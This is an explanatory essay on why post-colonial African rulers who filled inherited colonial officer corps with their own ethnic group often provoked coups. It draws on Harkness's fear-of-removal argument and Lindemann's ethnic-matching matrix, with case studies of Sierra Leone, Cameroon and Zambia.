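# Why African rulers who rebuilt colonial armies along ethnic lines often provoked coups

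## The armies African leaders inherited from colonial rule

Most of Europe's African colonies became independent between 1956 and the mid-1960s, and their new governments took over armies that Europeans had built. Adekson (1979), in *Ethnicity and Army Recruitment in Colonial Plural Societies*, names only two exceptions south of the Sahara, Ethiopia and Liberia. In many of these armies, the commissioned officers, who can order units to move, came from different ethnic groups than the new ruler. Some rulers accepted this. Others began filling the officer corps with co-ethnics, people of their own ethnic group, and many of these rulers faced a coup.

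Coups of every kind were common in the first decade of independence. An essay in *New Left Review* counted eleven African heads of state overthrown by the military within three years in the mid-1960s. By the time the South African journalist Ruth First wrote *The Barrel of a Gun* (1970), soldiers had overthrown governments in one in four of the continent's independent states. Few people had expected this in 1960, because the armies were small and, outside North Africa, had played no part in winning independence.

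### Who served and who commanded

Britain used its African armies mainly as police. Between the world wars the British-run units had about 19,000 Africans across the continent, and colonial governors sent them against tax revolts, strikes and nationalist demonstrations. Nearly all the officers were European. Before the Second World War a Nigerian soldier could rise no higher than battalion sergeant-major, and at that rank he still had to stand to attention for a British sergeant. As late as 1956 Britain created a new rank for senior African soldiers in East Africa, the effendi, whom only African troops had to salute.

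British officers chose recruits by a theory they had brought from India, which held that certain peoples were "martial races" with a natural gift for soldiering and that others, above all townspeople and the educated, were not, but their actual choices fit the theory rather badly. The Ashanti of the Gold Coast, now Ghana, had fought the British in several wars, the last in 1900, and had earned the grudging admiration of British officers. Yet Ruth First records that the idea of enlisting them in the Gold Coast regiment met bitter opposition on political grounds. The army wanted men it could rely on against other Africans, and it looked for them in poor and distant districts where soldiering was one of the few paid jobs.

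Ejiogu (2007), in *Colonial Army Recruitment Patterns and Post-Colonial Military Coups d'État in Africa*, traces this practice in Nigeria to Frederick Lugard, the British officer who conquered the north of the country and later governed it. When Lugard marched against the Fulani rulers of the north in 1903, most of his soldiers were runaway Hausa slaves and other people on the margins of that society. After he won, he kept the Fulani rulers in place as his agents. Recruits had to be loyal to the Crown, and schooling and city life counted against them. Lugard's rule was to arm groups that had little political power and few ties to the people they might have to shoot at. He had similarly used Sudanese soldiers in Uganda in the 1890s, where they remained outsiders.

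It is less certain how deliberate this was. *Martial Identities in Colonial Nigeria (c. 1900–1960)* describes a more mixed army than earlier historians had assumed, and a doctrine that changed with circumstances. Early in the century, British officers considered both the northern Hausa and the southwestern Yoruba martial. Then the Yoruba found better prospects and stopped enlisting, the Igbo of the southeast resisted recruitment, and the British decided that no southern Nigerians were martial. So the theory was at least partly an excuse, made up afterwards, for recruiting whoever was willing to join. Whether or not this was planned, the ranks filled with men from remote regions, while the nationalist parties that took power at independence often had their roots elsewhere.

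France had no equivalent of Britain's Indian army and used Africa as its main colonial source of soldiers. It introduced conscription there in 1912, took some 200,000 men from a population of eleven million by the end of the First World War, and later sent Africans to fight in Indochina and Algeria. French recruiters in West Africa also preferred certain peoples, choosing those of the dry interior, such as the Tukolor and Bambara, over those of the coastal forest. But France ran its African units from Dakar and Brazzaville without regard to the borders between colonies, so a territory like Dahomey (now Benin) had no army of its own until independence, when France created one by transferring African soldiers out of its own service. Dahomey's first chief of staff, Christophe Soglo, had enlisted in 1931 and spent five years fighting in Indochina. When France cut its forces in Africa in 1962,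 about 20,000 more men came home to join the new armies. In Togo, the returning soldiers who found no place in the army were Kabre, a people of the poor north.

In the Congo, Belgium also sought out supposed martial races for its colonial army, the Force Publique, but standing instructions required every platoon to mix at least four ethnic groups. The Belgians hoped this would make it harder for the soldiers to combine in a mutiny. The force had about 20,000 men for most of its history, with only 788 Europeans in charge of them in 1953. The Belgians did not train Congolese officers, and at independence in 1960 the most senior Africans in the force were three sergeant-majors.

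### Africanisation came late and then very fast

Africanisation, the replacement of European officers by Africans around independence, went more slowly in the armies than almost anywhere else in the colonial state. According to a paper on the Ghana Air Force website, 28 of the army's 212 officers were Ghanaian in December 1956, three months before independence, though Ruth First puts the share at independence at no more than a tenth. Between 1946 and 1957 the number of Ghanaians in senior civil service posts rose from 89 to 1,581, so a shortage of educated men can hardly be the whole reason for the army's delay. Britain reserved twenty places a year for West Africans at Sandhurst, its main officer academy, but reluctant selectors left some of them empty. Prosperous families in the coastal towns also looked down on soldiering. Applicants tended to be the sons of minor officials, small farmers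 and petty traders, for whom the army meant a free education.

East Africa began commissioning African officers even later. Kenya's first eight received their commissions in July 1961. By independence in December 1963, 80 of the country's 165 officers were African. Most were long-serving soldiers whom the British had commissioned directly or sent to Britain for a five-month course at Mons, a cadet school. Promotion was just as hurried. Of the 64 Kenyans who had passed through Mons by the end of 1964, 41 rose from second lieutenant to lieutenant the day after they finished (London School of Economics, 2023). Ten Kenyans became majors between the ages of 27 and 32, though reaching that rank normally took thirteen years of commissioned service. In neighbouring Tanganyika, one officer rose from captain to major-general during 1964.

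Sudan was the exception, with an all-Sudanese officer corps by independence in 1956, partly because a crash programme had commissioned 300 to 400 young men since 1953. A Sudanese general still seized power two years later, so slow Africanisation alone cannot explain the coups.

The hurry left a small group of young men in posts they could expect to hold for a very long time. Three Kenyans from the first batch of 1961 commanded the army in succession until 1979. Because such officers were far from retirement, a ruler who disliked the make-up of the corps and wanted his own people in command within a few years had to pass over or remove men in mid-career.

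The ethnic make-up of these armies often did not suit the new ruler. Kenya's colonial commanders promoted their first African officers from the ranks, so the officers came largely from the same ethnic groups as the soldiers. Of 81 African officers in August 1963, 31 were Kamba and 17 Kalenjin. Only seven were Kikuyu, the group of the incoming leader Jomo Kenyatta, and eight were Luo. The Kikuyu and Luo were the country's two largest groups and the main supporters of the governing party, but Britain had barred Kikuyu from enlisting during the Mau Mau rebellion of the 1950s. When Kenyatta's ministers complained, colonial officials answered that the army had virtually no Kikuyu or Luo soldiers to promote.

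Where armies chose officers by their schooling, the officers could come from different groups than the men below them. In Nigeria northerners made up 70 to 80 per cent of the ranks, while 22 of the 28 Africans whom Ejiogu lists as commissioned between 1946 and 1957 were southerners. *Today they are going to kill us* (2026) distinguishes ethnic rivalry in the Nigerian officer corps from regional rivalry and from resentment between men with different education and training.

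### Why the officers matter more than the ranks

The ethnic make-up of the officers matters more in explaining coups than that of the soldiers. An officer can order a company out of barracks at night, have the armoury opened, and post men at the radio station and the airport, and he needs few men to do it. According to First, sixty paratroopers overthrew the government of Dahomey in December 1967, Colonel Mobutu took the Congolese capital with 200 men in 1960, and about 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 were enough in Ghana in 1966. A ruler is therefore still vulnerable when most of the soldiers belong to his ethnic group but the officers belong to another.

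Coups usually depend on officers, but there are exceptions. In April 1968, privates and non-commissioned officers in Sierra Leone overthrew a military government and locked up most of the officer corps. They could act without officers because the whole army was one battalion, with fewer than fifty officers, and its power was concentrated in one barracks in the capital. Sergeants also played a leading part in Togo's 1963 coup.

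### Terms

Ethnic stacking means recruiting and promoting members of the ruler's ethnic group in the army or other armed units to secure their loyalty. Kenyatta did this when he staffed a paramilitary force, the General Service Unit, with Kikuyu. Restacking, a narrower term, means replacing the officer corps' existing ethnic pattern with one that favours the new ruler's group. Kenyatta also did this by bringing Kikuyu into the junior officer ranks of an army in which the Kamba were the largest group of officers.

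Whether a ruler has anything to restack depends on the officer corps he inherits. The corps is matched if the ruler's group dominates it at independence, or if no officers exist yet. Every other case is unmatched, and Kenya in 1963 is a clear example. An empty corps counts as matched because the ruler can appoint whom he likes without pushing anybody out, as in Cameroon, where France helped the first president build an officer corps after independence. A country without officers can still face unrest. The Congo had no Congolese officers in 1960, and its soldiers mutinied within days of independence, after their Belgian commander wrote on a blackboard that "After Independence = Before Independence". They were angry at Europeans who would not promote them, and no African ruler had yet tried to replace anyone.

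A coup attempt is an overt, unconstitutional attempt by soldiers or other state elites to remove the ruler, whether or not it succeeds. Lieutenant Arthur's failed bid to overthrow Ghana's military government in April 1967 therefore counts. Mutinies over pay are harder to classify. Ruth First includes the three East African mutinies of January 1964 in her list of coups, but in Kenya the soldiers demanded better wages and the departure of British officers and did not try to remove Kenyatta. Zirker, in *Tanzania and Uganda*, considers Tanganyika's mutiny the closest of the three to a political putsch. Totals of African coups can differ because of such differences in classification.

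In a self-coup, a ruler already in office seizes powers that the constitution does not give him. Milton Obote, Uganda's prime minister, carried one out in 1966. The country's president was the Kabaka, the king of Buganda. Obote sent the army against the Kabaka's palace, drove him into exile and took the presidency. This was not a coup attempt in the sense above, because nobody was trying to remove Obote.

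A purge is the dismissal, arrest or killing of officers thought disloyal. Idi Amin, the army commander who overthrew Obote in 1971, went on to kill perhaps five thousand Acholi and Langi soldiers, according to Zirker. Purges and restacking often go together, but either can happen without the other. A ruler may purge plotters of every ethnic group, including his own, or restack by bringing in new recruits without dismissing anyone.

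### Two ways to restack an army

A ruler can change the regular officer corps from within by deciding who enters the cadet schools, who gets promoted, who trains abroad and who retires early. He can admit co-ethnics at the bottom and let them rise, which may take twenty years, or he can move faster by promoting them over serving officers or dismissing those officers outright. Either way, the officers who stand to lose still command troops during the change, and they can see from the promotion lists what is happening.

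A ruler can also leave the regular officers in place and build a second force, usually a presidential guard, which he recruits from his own ethnic group and which answers to him alone. Once the guard is strong enough, he takes away the army's weapons or disbands its units. Kenyatta took only the first step, using his General Service Unit as a counterweight to the army but never disarming it. Unlike the first method, building a guard gives the ruler some protection while he proceeds. But the regular officers can see it growing, and at first it is too weak to stop a coup. A second force is also expensive. In 1966, Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, was already spending a seventh of its budget on a regular army of 1,500 men.

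Explanations for the coups that followed differ on whether replacing officers caused them. If it did, officers struck because they expected to lose their posts, and a ruler who inherited officers from other ethnic groups but left them in place should have been fairly safe. Another possibility is that the ethnic mismatch is dangerous in itself, whatever the ruler does about it. Or ethnicity may matter much less than it seems to, and soldiers may seize power because of pay, ambition and the weakness of poor states, in which case coups should be about as frequent where rulers left the officer corps alone. Timing also makes the cause hard to identify, because a ruler who already suspects a plot has every reason to start replacing his officers, and if the plotters then move, the replacement will look like the cause of a coup that would have happened anyway.

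## The argument that officers facing removal strike first

The political scientist Kristen Harkness makes the fullest case that replacing officers led to coups, in *The ethnic army and the state* (2016) and her book *When Soldiers Rebel* (2018). She argues that many African officers seized power to keep what they already had, acting while they still commanded troops because they saw that a ruler meant to push them out.

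The process starts when a ruler distrusts the army he has inherited. Many leaders at independence had reason to, because governments around them were falling and some had enemies at home. So the ruler follows the colonial model and begins to favour co-ethnics, and officers from other groups conclude that they will be removed in turn. They still command companies and battalions, but fewer after each round of appointments, so any who intend to resist must act soon.

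A coup attempt usually leads to more purges, whether or not it succeeds. If it fails, the ruler takes it as evidence that officers from the plotters' ethnic group are dangerous, and he dismisses more of them. If it succeeds, the new ruler inherits an army full of men who were loyal to his predecessor, and he purges them. In both cases another set of officers learns to expect removal, and the country is in a coup trap, where each coup makes the next more likely. Harkness finds nearly four times as many coup attempts in countries whose rulers tried to build an ethnic army out of a diverse officer corps as in other countries.

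### Timing, and why privileged groups rebel

Earlier scholars of ethnic violence mostly asked why badly treated groups rebel. Lieberman and Singh, for example, argue that a state raises the risk of violence when it writes ethnic categories into its censuses and laws. Researchers building on Ted Gurr's work look at the gap between what people expect and what they can get, and find more violence where ethnic groups differ widely in wealth, schooling or life expectancy. Cederman and his colleagues find that groups shut out of government are more likely to rebel.

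Harkness accepts that all of this matters, but objects that these conditions last for decades, while rebellion is rare. In the studies she cites, violent conflict began in fewer than one in a hundred group-years (one ethnic group observed for one year). If the gap in schooling between two groups is the same in 1965 and 1967, it can't explain why soldiers rebelled in 1967 but not in 1965. Rulers build or dismantle an ethnic army over a few years, and she expects trouble during those years. Her argument also explains long quiet periods under very unequal governments, when nobody's position is changing.

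This still leaves open why a ruler starts restacking when he does, since he may already have heard of a plot. That is one reason Harkness is interested in the years around independence. Europeans had chosen the officers whom the new rulers inherited, so the rulers' own fear of coups could not have shaped the corps at that point. For this reason, she calls decolonisation a relatively clean test. The test is less clean for a ruler's decision to change the corps, which fear of a coup could have influenced.

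She also objects that the earlier theories predict rebellion only from the people at the bottom. Excluded groups have grievances but lack officers and access to weapons, while groups secure in power have the means to rebel but no reason to. Officers who expect to lose their posts soon have both the means and a reason. They also have a lot to lose. Where jobs and favours pass through personal connections, an officer's post gives his relatives and followers access to the state, and some officers from a dominant group also fear revenge from those they have dominated.

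So the theory covers rulers who dismantle an ethnic army as well as rulers who build one. In Congo-Brazzaville, M'Boshi-dominated armed forces overthrew a newly elected government whose leader came from a rival group. Kenya fits the theory less well. When Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, succeeded Kenyatta, he began to dismantle Kikuyu control of the security forces, starting with the high command. In 1982 Kikuyu and Luo junior officers seized Nairobi airport and the radio station, but loyal army units defeated them within hours. The Kikuyu had a privileged position to defend, but the Luo had gained little from Kenyatta's appointments, so fear of losing privilege can hardly have been their motive.

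Cederman and his colleagues had already found that groups that had recently lost power were the most likely to fight a civil war, and they attributed this to the emotional shock of demotion. Harkness places the danger earlier, before the group has lost its position. She expects soldiers who are still in the army to try a coup first, because they can use the state's own weapons. Once the ruler has driven them out, their remaining option is insurgency.

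### Sierra Leone from 1964 to 1971

Harkness tests the argument on Sierra Leone and Cameroon, where early rulers built ethnic armies. Officers from other groups already held many posts in Sierra Leone but hardly any in Cameroon.

Sierra Leone became independent from Britain in 1961 under Milton Margai, whose Sierra Leone People's Party drew most of its support from the Mende of the south and east. The opposition All People's Congress was strongest among northern peoples such as the Temne and Limba. It later won over the Krio, descendants of freed slaves, who lived in and around the capital, Freetown. When Milton Margai died in 1964, his brother Albert succeeded him, sacked most of the ministers who had opposed his succession, and formed a cabinet of eleven with five Mende and one Temne.

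Albert Margai also took over the recruitment of officers. The Mende share of the officer corps was 26 per cent in 1964 and rose to 52 per cent within a year of his takeover. The Sierra Leone Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Historical Antecedents to the Conflict*, part of an official inquiry into the country's later civil war, gives the same percentages. It adds that Margai promoted David Lansana, a Gola with ties to the Mende, unusually fast until he commanded the whole force. The army was so small that everyone in it would have noticed the increase in Mende officers, which in a corps of fifty would have been from thirteen to twenty-six.

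On 9 February 1967, five weeks before a general election, Margai announced that he had uncovered a coup plot. He had eight officers arrested and accused two prominent Krio civilians of sponsoring them. One of the eight was John Bangura, the deputy commander and the only Temne among the army's six most senior officers. If the plot was real, it fits Harkness's argument well, since a Mende officer corps would have had no room for men like Bangura and his colleagues. But it may not have been real. The commission lists the announcement, along with a failed bill to create a one-party state, among the steps Margai allegedly took to avoid losing the election. If there was no plot, the arrests were a purge, not a response to a planned coup.

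Margai lost the election anyway. The All People's Congress won 32 seats to his party's 28, and four independents who might have kept him in office refused to support him as prime minister. On 21 March the governor-general was swearing in the opposition leader, Siaka Stevens, when a Mende lieutenant arrested both men, apparently on Lansana's orders. Lansana declared martial law. Two days later other officers arrested him and set up a military government, the National Reformation Council. The commission calls the men who removed Lansana junior soldiers, while *Elections and Coups in Sierra Leone, 1967* (2008) describes them as senior army officers, which fits better with the council's membership.

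Lansana's coup matches what Harkness says about privileged groups. Lansana had gained more than anyone from Margai's promotions, and a government that depended on northern votes was likely to undo them. He was also close to Margai, which might have been reason enough for the coup. The second coup, on 23 March, is harder to explain this way. Many of Lansana's fellow Mende officers disliked what he had done and thought the army should keep out of politics, so the men who overthrew him can't have been acting only for groups that the Mende promotions had threatened.

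The dates are a further difficulty. Mende officers were already a majority by about 1965, but the officers Margai had passed over made no known move for well over a year, if they made one at all. Fear of removal would have been reason enough to act in 1965. An election triggered the crisis in 1967. Harkness's argument can account for this if the election changed what officers expected, with northerners fearing a one-party state if Margai won and Mende officers fearing their own removal if he lost. That is plausible, but it means the election explains much of the timing.

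After a coup by rank-and-file soldiers ended military rule in April 1968, Bangura returned and briefly headed the country before handing power to Stevens. According to the Sierra Leone Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the gains that southerners and easterners had made under Albert Margai were reversed under Stevens. Mende officers could now expect to lose their posts.

But the leader of the next attempt was not a Mende. *Sierra Leone (1961-present)*, a University of Central Arkansas chronology of the country's conflicts, records that Stevens discovered a military plot and declared a state of emergency in September 1970. His government then put down a rebellion in January 1971 and another on 23 March, in which four people died. Bangura, who had put Stevens in office three years earlier, led the March attempt, and Stevens had him executed. The Temne had been among Stevens's main supporters,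 so a simple contest between north and south does not explain the attempt. Bangura may have felt his own position weakening, but there is little evidence of his motives.

Stevens survived with help from Guinea, which sent about 200 soldiers to protect him five days after the March rebellion. He also built up a paramilitary police unit with heavier weapons than the army's, recruited from small ethnic groups such as the Koranko and Limba. He kept the army short of training and in 1974 gave its chief a seat in parliament. He stayed in power until 1985.

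### Cameroon under Ahidjo

Ahmadou Ahidjo, a northerner, ruled Cameroon from independence in 1960 until he resigned in 1982. Because the officer corps was almost empty at independence, he could fill it with co-ethnics, and France helped him build the corps. He faced no coup attempt in his 22 years in power. One came in 1984, against his successor.

The comparison is useful because both rulers stacked their armies. If soldiers rebelled simply because the ruler's group had the best posts, Ahidjo should have been in danger too. Excluded groups in Cameroon had grievances, and a rebellion in the south lasted much of the 1960s. But the men with those grievances were not army officers about to lose their commands, so they could not attempt a coup. They fought in the bush, where Ahidjo's army, gendarmes and paramilitaries defeated them.

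However, Ahidjo also protected himself in ways that had little to do with choosing the right officers. *The Military and Autocratic Stability in Cameroon* describes how he played rival forces off against each other, made commanders answer to him personally and gave soldiers generous benefits. Cameroon also had only one ruling party, so it had no election like Sierra Leone's in 1967, when an officer could see his patron's opponent being sworn in. With only two countries and so many differences between them, it is impossible to say how much of Ahidjo's safety came from the empty officer corps. The comparison can do little more than make Harkness's mechanism believable and rule out the idea that stacking always leads to a coup.

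### The officer's choice in numbers

A small model helps show when fear of removal leads to a coup. The numbers are illustrative, not Harkness's. An officer from the wrong ethnic group expects a purge. Keeping his post is worth 0 to him, losing it −5, a successful coup 10, and a failed one −10. If he acts now, while he and his friends still command troops, the coup has a 0.4 chance of success. After the next purge, the chance will be 0.1.

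Acting now is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2. Acting later is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8. An officer who waits and then loses his post will go quietly, because −8 is worse than the −5 he gets by leaving. If p is his risk of removal, waiting is worth −5p. He acts now if −2 is better than −5p, which is true when p is above 0.4. So an officer who puts his risk of removal at 30 per cent waits, and one who puts it at 50 per cent joins the plot, even though he thinks the coup will probably fail.

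The officer acts early because the purge would reduce his chance of success. Suppose instead that it would leave that chance at 0.4. He could then wait and rebel only if he was on the list. With a risk p of being removed, waiting would be worth −2p, which is better than the −2 from a coup now unless he is certain to go, so he would never move early. If the purge would cut his chance to 0.3, a late coup is worth −4, and he moves early when his risk of removal is above 50 per cent. If the purge would weaken him further, he would move early at a lower risk.

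The answer also depends heavily on how good his chances are today:

| Chance that a coup succeeds now | Value of acting now | He acts if his risk of removal is above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −5 | never |
| 30% | −4 | 80% |
| 40% | −2 | 40% |
| 45% | −1 | 20% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% |

If a coup's chance of success is 25 per cent or less, even an officer who is sure to lose his post is better off accepting removal. Above 50 per cent, he gains from a coup whether or not anyone threatens him, and ambition is enough to explain what he does. Harkness's argument matters most between these two figures. An officer's chances also depend on how many others will join him, which depends on how many feel threatened. A ruler who frightens the whole corps at once may therefore raise the chance of success from 30 to 45 per cent. A 25 per cent risk of removal, which no officer would have acted on before, is then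 enough to make a coup worthwhile.

An officer may also expect more than one purge. If each of the next two carries a 25 per cent risk of removal, his chance of keeping his post through both is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 per cent. His total risk is then about 44 per cent, just above the threshold for striking first, though neither purge alone would have provoked him.

The ruler might offer compensation, such as a pension or a good civilian job. If this reduces the officer's loss on removal from 5 to 3, he attempts a coup only when his risk of removal is above two thirds. If the loss is less than 2, he doesn't attempt one at any level of risk, because even certain removal is better than a coup worth −2.

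Violence has the opposite effect. If removal means prison or death, and is as bad for the officer as a failed coup, his loss from it rises to 10. He would then rather make a desperate late attempt, worth −8, than submit, so waiting is worth −8p and he acts early once his risk of removal passes 25 per cent. This is one way a coup trap could worsen. When a ruler kills the officers he purges, the next group learns that removal is worse than it had thought, and will strike at a lower risk of it.

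Unlike the officer in the model, real officers have no such figures, may badly misjudge their chances, and sometimes care about the country or their friends as well as themselves. The officer in the model also acts on what he believes, so a rumour can lead to a coup even if the ruler is planning no purge. Idi Amin claimed in 1971 that he had acted to prevent a purge, but such a claim is weak evidence that one was coming, because a coup leader might have believed a false rumour, and an ambitious officer would say the same thing.

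### Why officers doubt a promise not to purge

A ruler could calm his officers by promising to leave them in their posts if they believed him, since their estimate of the risk of removal would fall below the threshold. But the main thing that holds him to the promise is their power to overthrow him. Once his co-ethnics fill so many posts that a coup has only one chance in ten of succeeding, he can dismiss the remaining officers at little risk, and they can foresee this when he makes the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides might prefer a bargain in which the officers stay loyal and keep their jobs, but the ruler can't bind himself to honour it later.

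The ruler also loses nothing by making the promise. A ruler who is preparing a purge has good reason to reassure the officers he means to dismiss, so they would hear the same promise from him as from a sincere ruler.

A ruler's good behaviour is only slightly better evidence of his intentions. Sudduth, whose work Harkness cites, finds that leaders at high risk of overthrow often avoid purging because a purge might set off the coup they fear. A year without dismissals could therefore mean that the ruler is content with his officers, or that he is waiting until he is strong enough to move against them. Officers can still learn something from appointments. A ruler who planned a purge would be less likely to keep giving men from other ethnic groups command of the units near the capital, because doing so makes him less safe.

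Officers also cannot assume that the ruler will keep them for fear that their ethnic group will rebel. Roessler, whom Harkness also discusses, argues that rulers in weak states often expel ethnic rivals from government, knowing that this makes civil war more likely, because rivals inside the government can remove them faster than rebels in the provinces can. Harkness thinks exclusion may raise the risk of both coups and civil war, at least for a time, and that rulers may accept this to be safer later. On either view, a ruler can have a sensible reason to break his word to the officers.

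The ruler has the same trouble with his officers. They might sincerely promise not to overthrow him, but as long as a coup has a 40 per cent chance of success, he has to worry that they will change their minds. If he protects himself by appointing a few more co-ethnics, he alarms the other officers further, and the two sides can end up fighting even if neither wants to. Even a ruler whom everybody trusts cannot bind his successor. The firmest guarantees from Albert Margai would not have protected his Mende officers under Stevens.

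Compensation can partly solve the problem, depending on when the officer receives it. Suppose a pension would reduce the officer's loss on removal from 5 to 1, but the ruler pays it only after the officer has given up his command. By then the ruler no longer needs to please him. If the officer thinks the payments will come with probability q, his expected loss is 5 − 4q, which is below 2 only if q is above 75 per cent. A lump sum in advance would remove that doubt, but the ruler would then have to trust an officer who has the money and still commands troops.

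Rulers also gave new posts to men they wanted to remove. When Albert Margai doubted the loyalty of an acting chief justice, he replaced him and made him Sierra Leone's representative at the United Nations. Such a post makes the loss of the old one easier to accept and takes the man out of the country, though he may keep his following at home. Bangura spent part of 1967 at the embassy in Washington, and by the following spring he was commanding the army.

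## The argument that matching army to government protects rulers

Coups may come from a mismatch between government and army, when the people who govern and the officers who command belong to different ethnic groups. On this view, a ruler who has filled both with his own people is fairly safe. In Sierra Leone, Albert Margai's government and officer corps both leaned towards the Mende, and the crisis came in March 1967, when voters rejected the government and left the officers in place. The mismatch argument makes more sense of this timing than fear of removal, which does not easily explain why the officers Margai had passed over waited so long, if they acted at all.

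The political scientist Donald Horowitz argued in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985) that commanders with close ethnic ties to civilian leaders would be more loyal to them. He thought the line between soldiers and politicians was so easily crossed that nobody could understand ethnic rivalry in an army without also looking at the government.

Statistical studies from the 1970s to the early 1990s mostly compared countries by the number and size of their ethnic groups. Their results contradicted each other. Some linked coups to having many groups, others linked them to having one dominant group, and other researchers then failed to reproduce these findings. Lindemann (2011), in *The Ethnic Politics of Coup Avoidance*, objects that such figures describe the population but leave out who holds official posts.

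Two other scholars asked why some African states had escaped coups. David Goldsworthy (1981) studied sixteen of them. He thought a legitimate government might help, but that rulers mostly relied on techniques such as recruiting soldiers by ethnic or family ties, teaching them the party's ideas, giving officers civilian jobs, building a paramilitary force or finding a foreign protector. Decalo (1989), writing when soldiers governed well over half of the continent's states, found seven strategies in the twelve stable states he examined in *Modalities of Civil-Military Stability in Africa*. Lindemann (2010) complains in *Civilian control of the military in Tanzania and Zambia* that both men listed many factors without showing which mattered most. In his 2011 article, he takes one of these factors, the ethnic fit between government and army, and works out when it should prevent a coup.

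### Lindemann's matrix

Lindemann sorts governments and armies into three types by looking at their key posts. In a biased one, a single ethnic group monopolises these posts. In a polarised one, two rival groups divide them. A balanced one has no clear ethnic bias. Combining the types gives nine cases, each with an expected risk of a coup:

| | Biased army | Polarised army | Balanced army |
|---|---|---|---|
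| **Biased government** | Low if both favour the same group, otherwise high | High | Medium |
| **Polarised government** | High | High | Medium |
| **Balanced government** | Medium | Medium | Low |

If the army and the government are both ethnically balanced, officers from every group hold commands and see their own people in the cabinet, so few of them have an ethnic reason to plot. Plotting is also difficult because an officer who wants to overthrow the government has to sound out colleagues from other groups, and any of them may report him.

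When the government and the army favour the same ethnic groups, the ruler should be safe from coups. The commanders have ethnic ties to the ministers, and members of other groups, such as the southern rebels in Ahidjo's Cameroon, are too far from the important posts to organise a coup.

Lindemann expects a high risk of a coup when the same two rivals divide both government and army, even though the two institutions match just as closely. Each faction in the cabinet looks for allies from its own group in the army. Both then have soldiers, and neither can be sure that the other won't use them first. The weaker faction may try to seize the government, or the stronger may strike to prevent it. This fear is similar to the one that motivates officers in Harkness's account, but it can arise without a purge.

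In the remaining high-risk cases, the army's ethnic makeup doesn't match the government's. Officers from a group with no place in government can use the army to get one. If two groups share the government but only one controls the army, officers from that group can join its civilian members to take sole control of the government. If one group holds the government but two share the army, officers from the group with no ministers have a similar reason to stage a coup.

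Lindemann expects only a medium risk of a coup when either the army or the government is ethnically balanced and the other is not. A biased army could easily overthrow a balanced government, but its officers would struggle to justify a coup, and their civilian kin already hold government posts they could lose. A partisan government with a balanced army has many enemies, but officers from different groups watch each other.

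*Rethinking Coup Risk* objects that African armies are so alike that studies of how they are organised, including Horowitz's, could hardly predict which governments would fall. The objection has less force against Lindemann, because the ethnic make-up of armies varied a great deal. A bigger weakness is that he gives no percentage at which a balanced army becomes a biased one, so two careful researchers could put the same country in different cells of his matrix. The matrix also explains little about timing, since a country can stay in a high-risk cell for years before anything happens. Harkness finds the same fault with older theories of ethnic violence.

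### Zambia

Zambia is Lindemann's example of balance. The British had recruited its colonial regiment from all parts of the country, so Kenneth Kaunda, president from independence in 1964 until 1991, inherited an army that no group dominated. He tried to preserve that balance. A quota system brought men from every province and district into each unit, and the army deliberately posted soldiers away from their home areas. Kaunda also shared out cabinet posts and senior commands among the country's main language groups, a practice he called ethnic balancing.

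Lindemann checked whether Kaunda did so by identifying the language group of every minister and deputy minister. The table gives his averages for the "inner core", the president and the ministers his interviewees considered most important. Frederick Chiluba and Levy Mwanawasa were Kaunda's successors.

| Language group | Population, 2000 (%) | Kaunda, 1964–72 | Kaunda, 1974–90 | Chiluba, 1992–98 | Mwanawasa, 2002–08 |
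|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba | 41.7 | 33.3 | 41.9 | 45.8 | 38.2 |
| Nyanja | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.1 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| Tonga | 13.9 | 18.1 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 35.7 |
| Northwestern | 7.7 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Barotse | 6.9 | 15.6 | 13.7 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| Other | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 10.6 | 2.5 |

Under Kaunda, each language group's share of posts matched its share of the population fairly closely, although Barotse speakers held about twice their share. Lindemann considers Mwanawasa's government broadly national too, but the evidence for this is less convincing. Tonga speakers were 14 per cent of the population and held more than a third of the key posts, while Nyanja speakers were nearly a quarter of the population and held fewer than one in twenty. The full cabinet was less lopsided, but Bemba and Tonga speakers together held 74 per cent of the inner core, which might count as polarised under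 a stricter reading of Lindemann's definitions.

Lindemann's evidence on the army is much thinner. He had no detailed information on the whole officer corps, so he looked at the top commanders instead. From 1976 until the end of Kaunda's one-party state, fourteen men commanded the defence force or one of its services. Five were Bemba speakers, five Nyanja, two Barotse, one Tonga and one Northwestern. None of the eleven commanders after 1991 was a Barotse speaker. Peter Matoka, one of Kaunda's longest-serving ministers, told Lindemann that it had helped to start with a commander from a small group, the Lenje. Matoka thought tribal feeling might have grown if the first had been a Bemba.

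Zambia still had three coup attempts. In October 1980, during an economic crisis, businessmen who disliked the government's policies recruited a few discontented officers, mostly Bemba speakers like themselves, and loyal forces arrested them after a short gun battle. In June 1990, after food riots, Lieutenant Mwamba Luchembe and a few followers held the national radio station for several hours. In October 1997 a Captain Lungu, who called himself Captain Solo, and a few comrades took the station again. They seem to have been supporters of Kaunda's old party whom the army had dismissed. The events of 1990 and 1997 were clearly attempts, since the men seized the station and announced that they had taken power, though Lindemann's 2010 paper lists them only as plots.

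The plotters of 1990 and 1997 were junior officers, and none of the three plots found much support higher up. Lindemann thinks this was because every group already had a share of the government and the army, so nobody could rally one group against the rest. Malimba Masheke, who commanded the army under Kaunda and later became his prime minister, thought coups failed mainly because officers from rival groups watched one another, though he was describing a system he had helped to run. If he was right, ethnic balance made Zambian coups fail but did little to stop people attempting them. In 1980 and 1990, the economy gave plotters a motive unrelated to ethnicity.

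Kaunda also relied on more than ethnic balance. His military intelligence department had agents at every level of the army and helped uncover the 1980 plot. Party committees operated in the barracks. Soldiers received free maize meal and cheap beer, and senior officers became ministers and district governors. Masheke said these appointments taught officers that they could reach high office without taking up arms. In 2010 Lindemann himself attributed civilian control to party control, access to state money and inclusive recruitment. A year later he treated the first two as rival explanations and judged them inadequate, because the new government of 1991 abolished the party committees, left military intelligence short of money and cut defence budgets sharply, yet no coup succeeded.

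This argument is reasonable, but coup activity fell across Africa from the mid-1990s, so Zambia's survival after that needs less explaining. Officers also found other income. Many took part in lucrative corruption under Chiluba, and the number of Zambian observers on well-paid peacekeeping missions rose from 8 in 1994 to 108 in 2008.

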